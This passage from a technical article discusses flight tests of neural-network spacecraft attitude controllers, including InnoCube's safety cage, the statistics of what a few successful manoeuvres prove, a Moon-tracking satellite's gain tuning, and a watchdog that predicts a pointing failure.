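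The third wheel turns the satellite about its long axis, where $J$ is much smaller. Its first limit of 500 revolutions per minute allowed about 17 degrees per second, but the later limit of 700 allowed about 24, more than the permitted 20. So on that axis the cage also had to measure the satellite's rotation and switch the policy off if the satellite turned too fast.

When any measurement exceeds its limit, the cage disables the controller and stops sending commands to the wheels. It later turns the wheels off to save power, and the satellite tumbles until operators reset it. InnoCube can survive this because the solar panels on its four long sides together generate more power than it uses, even while it tumbles. As a further precaution, each experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

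The cage never had to intervene during the LeLaR experiments. This is a good sign for the policy, but it means the flights did not test whether the cage would have worked.

Few risky manoeuvres can be stopped this easily. A spacecraft that shuts down its controller 10 metres from another, while approaching at 10 centimetres per second, will drift into it in under two minutes. A lander that shuts down its engine while hovering 100 metres above the Moon will hit the ground about 11 seconds later at 18 metres per second. Both need a second controller that can take over at once and fly well. Astrobee had one, but it only had to hold the robot still in a room.

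### What a few flights can prove

The $3/n$ rule is too rough for a handful of trials. If a controller fails with probability $p$, it completes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The exact 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

For the seven manoeuvres of 17 December, this gives an upper limit of about 35% on the failure rate. A policy that fails one turn in three could still plausibly produce such a record. Adding the six turns from the other set lowers the limit to 21%.

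To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, engineers need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

trials without a failure. At seven manoeuvres per experiment, InnoCube would need 428 experiments. A single failure would increase the number again. Few missions could spare that much time, and for docking or landing the trials would be far more expensive.

The seven manoeuvres were probably not independent either, because they took place within 15 minutes, at similar temperatures and with the same wheels already running. The random delay occurs when the satellite switches its wheels on, so the sequence tested it only once. One success leaves an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, which is practically no information. If the team had restarted the wheels before each manoeuvre, they would have tested the delay seven times.

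Simulation supplies many more trials than flight does, so Stewart and colleagues could estimate their policy's simulated success rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. But more simulated turns would not have revealed InnoCube's wheel delays, because the simulator did not model them. Flights are most useful for finding such omissions. Engineers can then correct the simulator and use it to estimate how often the controller fails.

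InnoCube's operators could have accepted a failure rate of 35%, because a failed turn would have left the satellite tumbling harmlessly. The same record would not justify using the policy to dock a spacecraft with a crewed station.

### The attempt on OPS-SAT

An earlier project had tried to fly a learned attitude controller on OPS-SAT. Airbus reported on the project, called HOPAS, in 2022. According to Djebko and colleagues, its policy was meant to add a correction to a conventional controller's command:

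$$u = u_{\text{standard}} + u_{\text{learned}} .$$

This arrangement is attractive because engineers can cap the learned correction. If the correction can never exceed a tenth of the available torque, for example, the standard controller can overpower it and still turn the spacecraft. The cap also limits how much the policy can help, particularly after a fault that the standard controller handles badly.

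The complete loop, in which the policy's corrections move the satellite, ran only in simulation and ground tests. Djebko and colleagues do not say why, so this is not clear evidence that anyone distrusted the policy.

### A satellite that followed the Moon

Lupu and colleagues describe a small satellite that used a network to find the Moon and then turned towards it. The California Institute of Technology and The Aerospace Corporation ran the experiment. The network learned partly in orbit. People on the ground labelled 40 thermal images and sent up the labels, and the satellite's computer trained the network on them for about 13 minutes.

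The first attempt to follow the Moon, on 25 November 2025, ended when the code crashed. On the second, on 10 December, the filter that estimates the Moon's position from successive images gave increasingly wrong answers. In January the team changed the settings between runs:

| Run in January 2026 | Images per second | Gain | Average error over three minutes (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 1 | 2 | 200 |
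| 9 January | 1 | 2 | 580 |
| 10 January | 2 | 1 | 177 |
| 26 January | 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 30 January | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |

The gain sets how far the satellite turns in response to an error. A gain of 1 looks ideal, because the satellite should then turn exactly as far as it needs to. It fails when the image is out of date. Suppose each correction uses an image that is one step old:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - g\,e_{k-1} ,$$

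where $e_k$ is the pointing error at step $k$ and $g$ is the gain. If the error starts at 100 pixels and $g = 1$, it goes 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and so on forever. With $g = 2$ the swings grow. With $g = 0.5$ the error goes 100, 100, 50, 0, −25, −25 and soon dies away. The real satellite had a more complicated delay, and the team changed other settings too, but its behaviour followed the same pattern.

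Part of the delay came from ordinary camera software, which stored up to four images before passing them on. At one image per second, the network could receive an image several seconds old. On 9 January the team reduced the number of stored images to one, but the gain was still 2 and the satellite swung more than before. After the later corrections, only small oscillations remained, which Lupu and colleagues attribute to noise in the network's outline of the Moon.

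This team could find the cause of its trouble because the network's output was easy to check. The network marked the Moon in an image, and anyone could see whether the mark was right. The filter, the gain and the attitude commands were all conventional. Astrobee's policy went directly from errors to forces, with no intermediate result that a person could check against reality. Combining a network with readable code made failures easier to investigate, even though nobody could explain how the network found the Moon.

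### A network that chose where to point

Hobbs and colleagues described another flight in October 2026. A network on a small satellite chose target attitudes, and a conventional controller turned the satellite to them. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came close to the chosen direction, the requirements conflicted, and the network correctly turned the sensor away from the Sun.

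The work grew out of a US Air Force research programme. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, 2025) names uncertainty, opaqueness, brittleness and inflexibility as barriers to trust in such systems. The flight team tried to overcome these barriers mainly through testing. They ran thousands of simulations, then ten tests with the network on the flight processor and eight that added the satellite's control electronics and wheels.

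In the processor tests, the team found an error in the calculation of the target attitudes. They also found that the network was sending new targets before the satellite had settled from the last turn, so they made it send them less often. After the flight, they reran the simulations from the satellite's actual starting conditions, and the simulated attitudes usually matched the real ones to within five degrees. This is a useful check on the simulator, but it is easier than predicting the flight beforehand.

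The team also tried a watchdog that reads the activity of the network's internal units. They fitted it to simulated runs to estimate the probability that the network would meet both requirements. When they applied it to the flight data, the estimate began to fall about 900 seconds into the test. The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so the watchdog would have given nearly six minutes of warning.

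A warning that early could give a spacecraft time to switch to a standard controller. But this was one event, and the satellite lost its pointing because the Sun was approaching, which engineers could have predicted from the orbit alone. A failure like Astrobee's, which nobody had predicted or could explain afterwards, would be a harder test of the watchdog.
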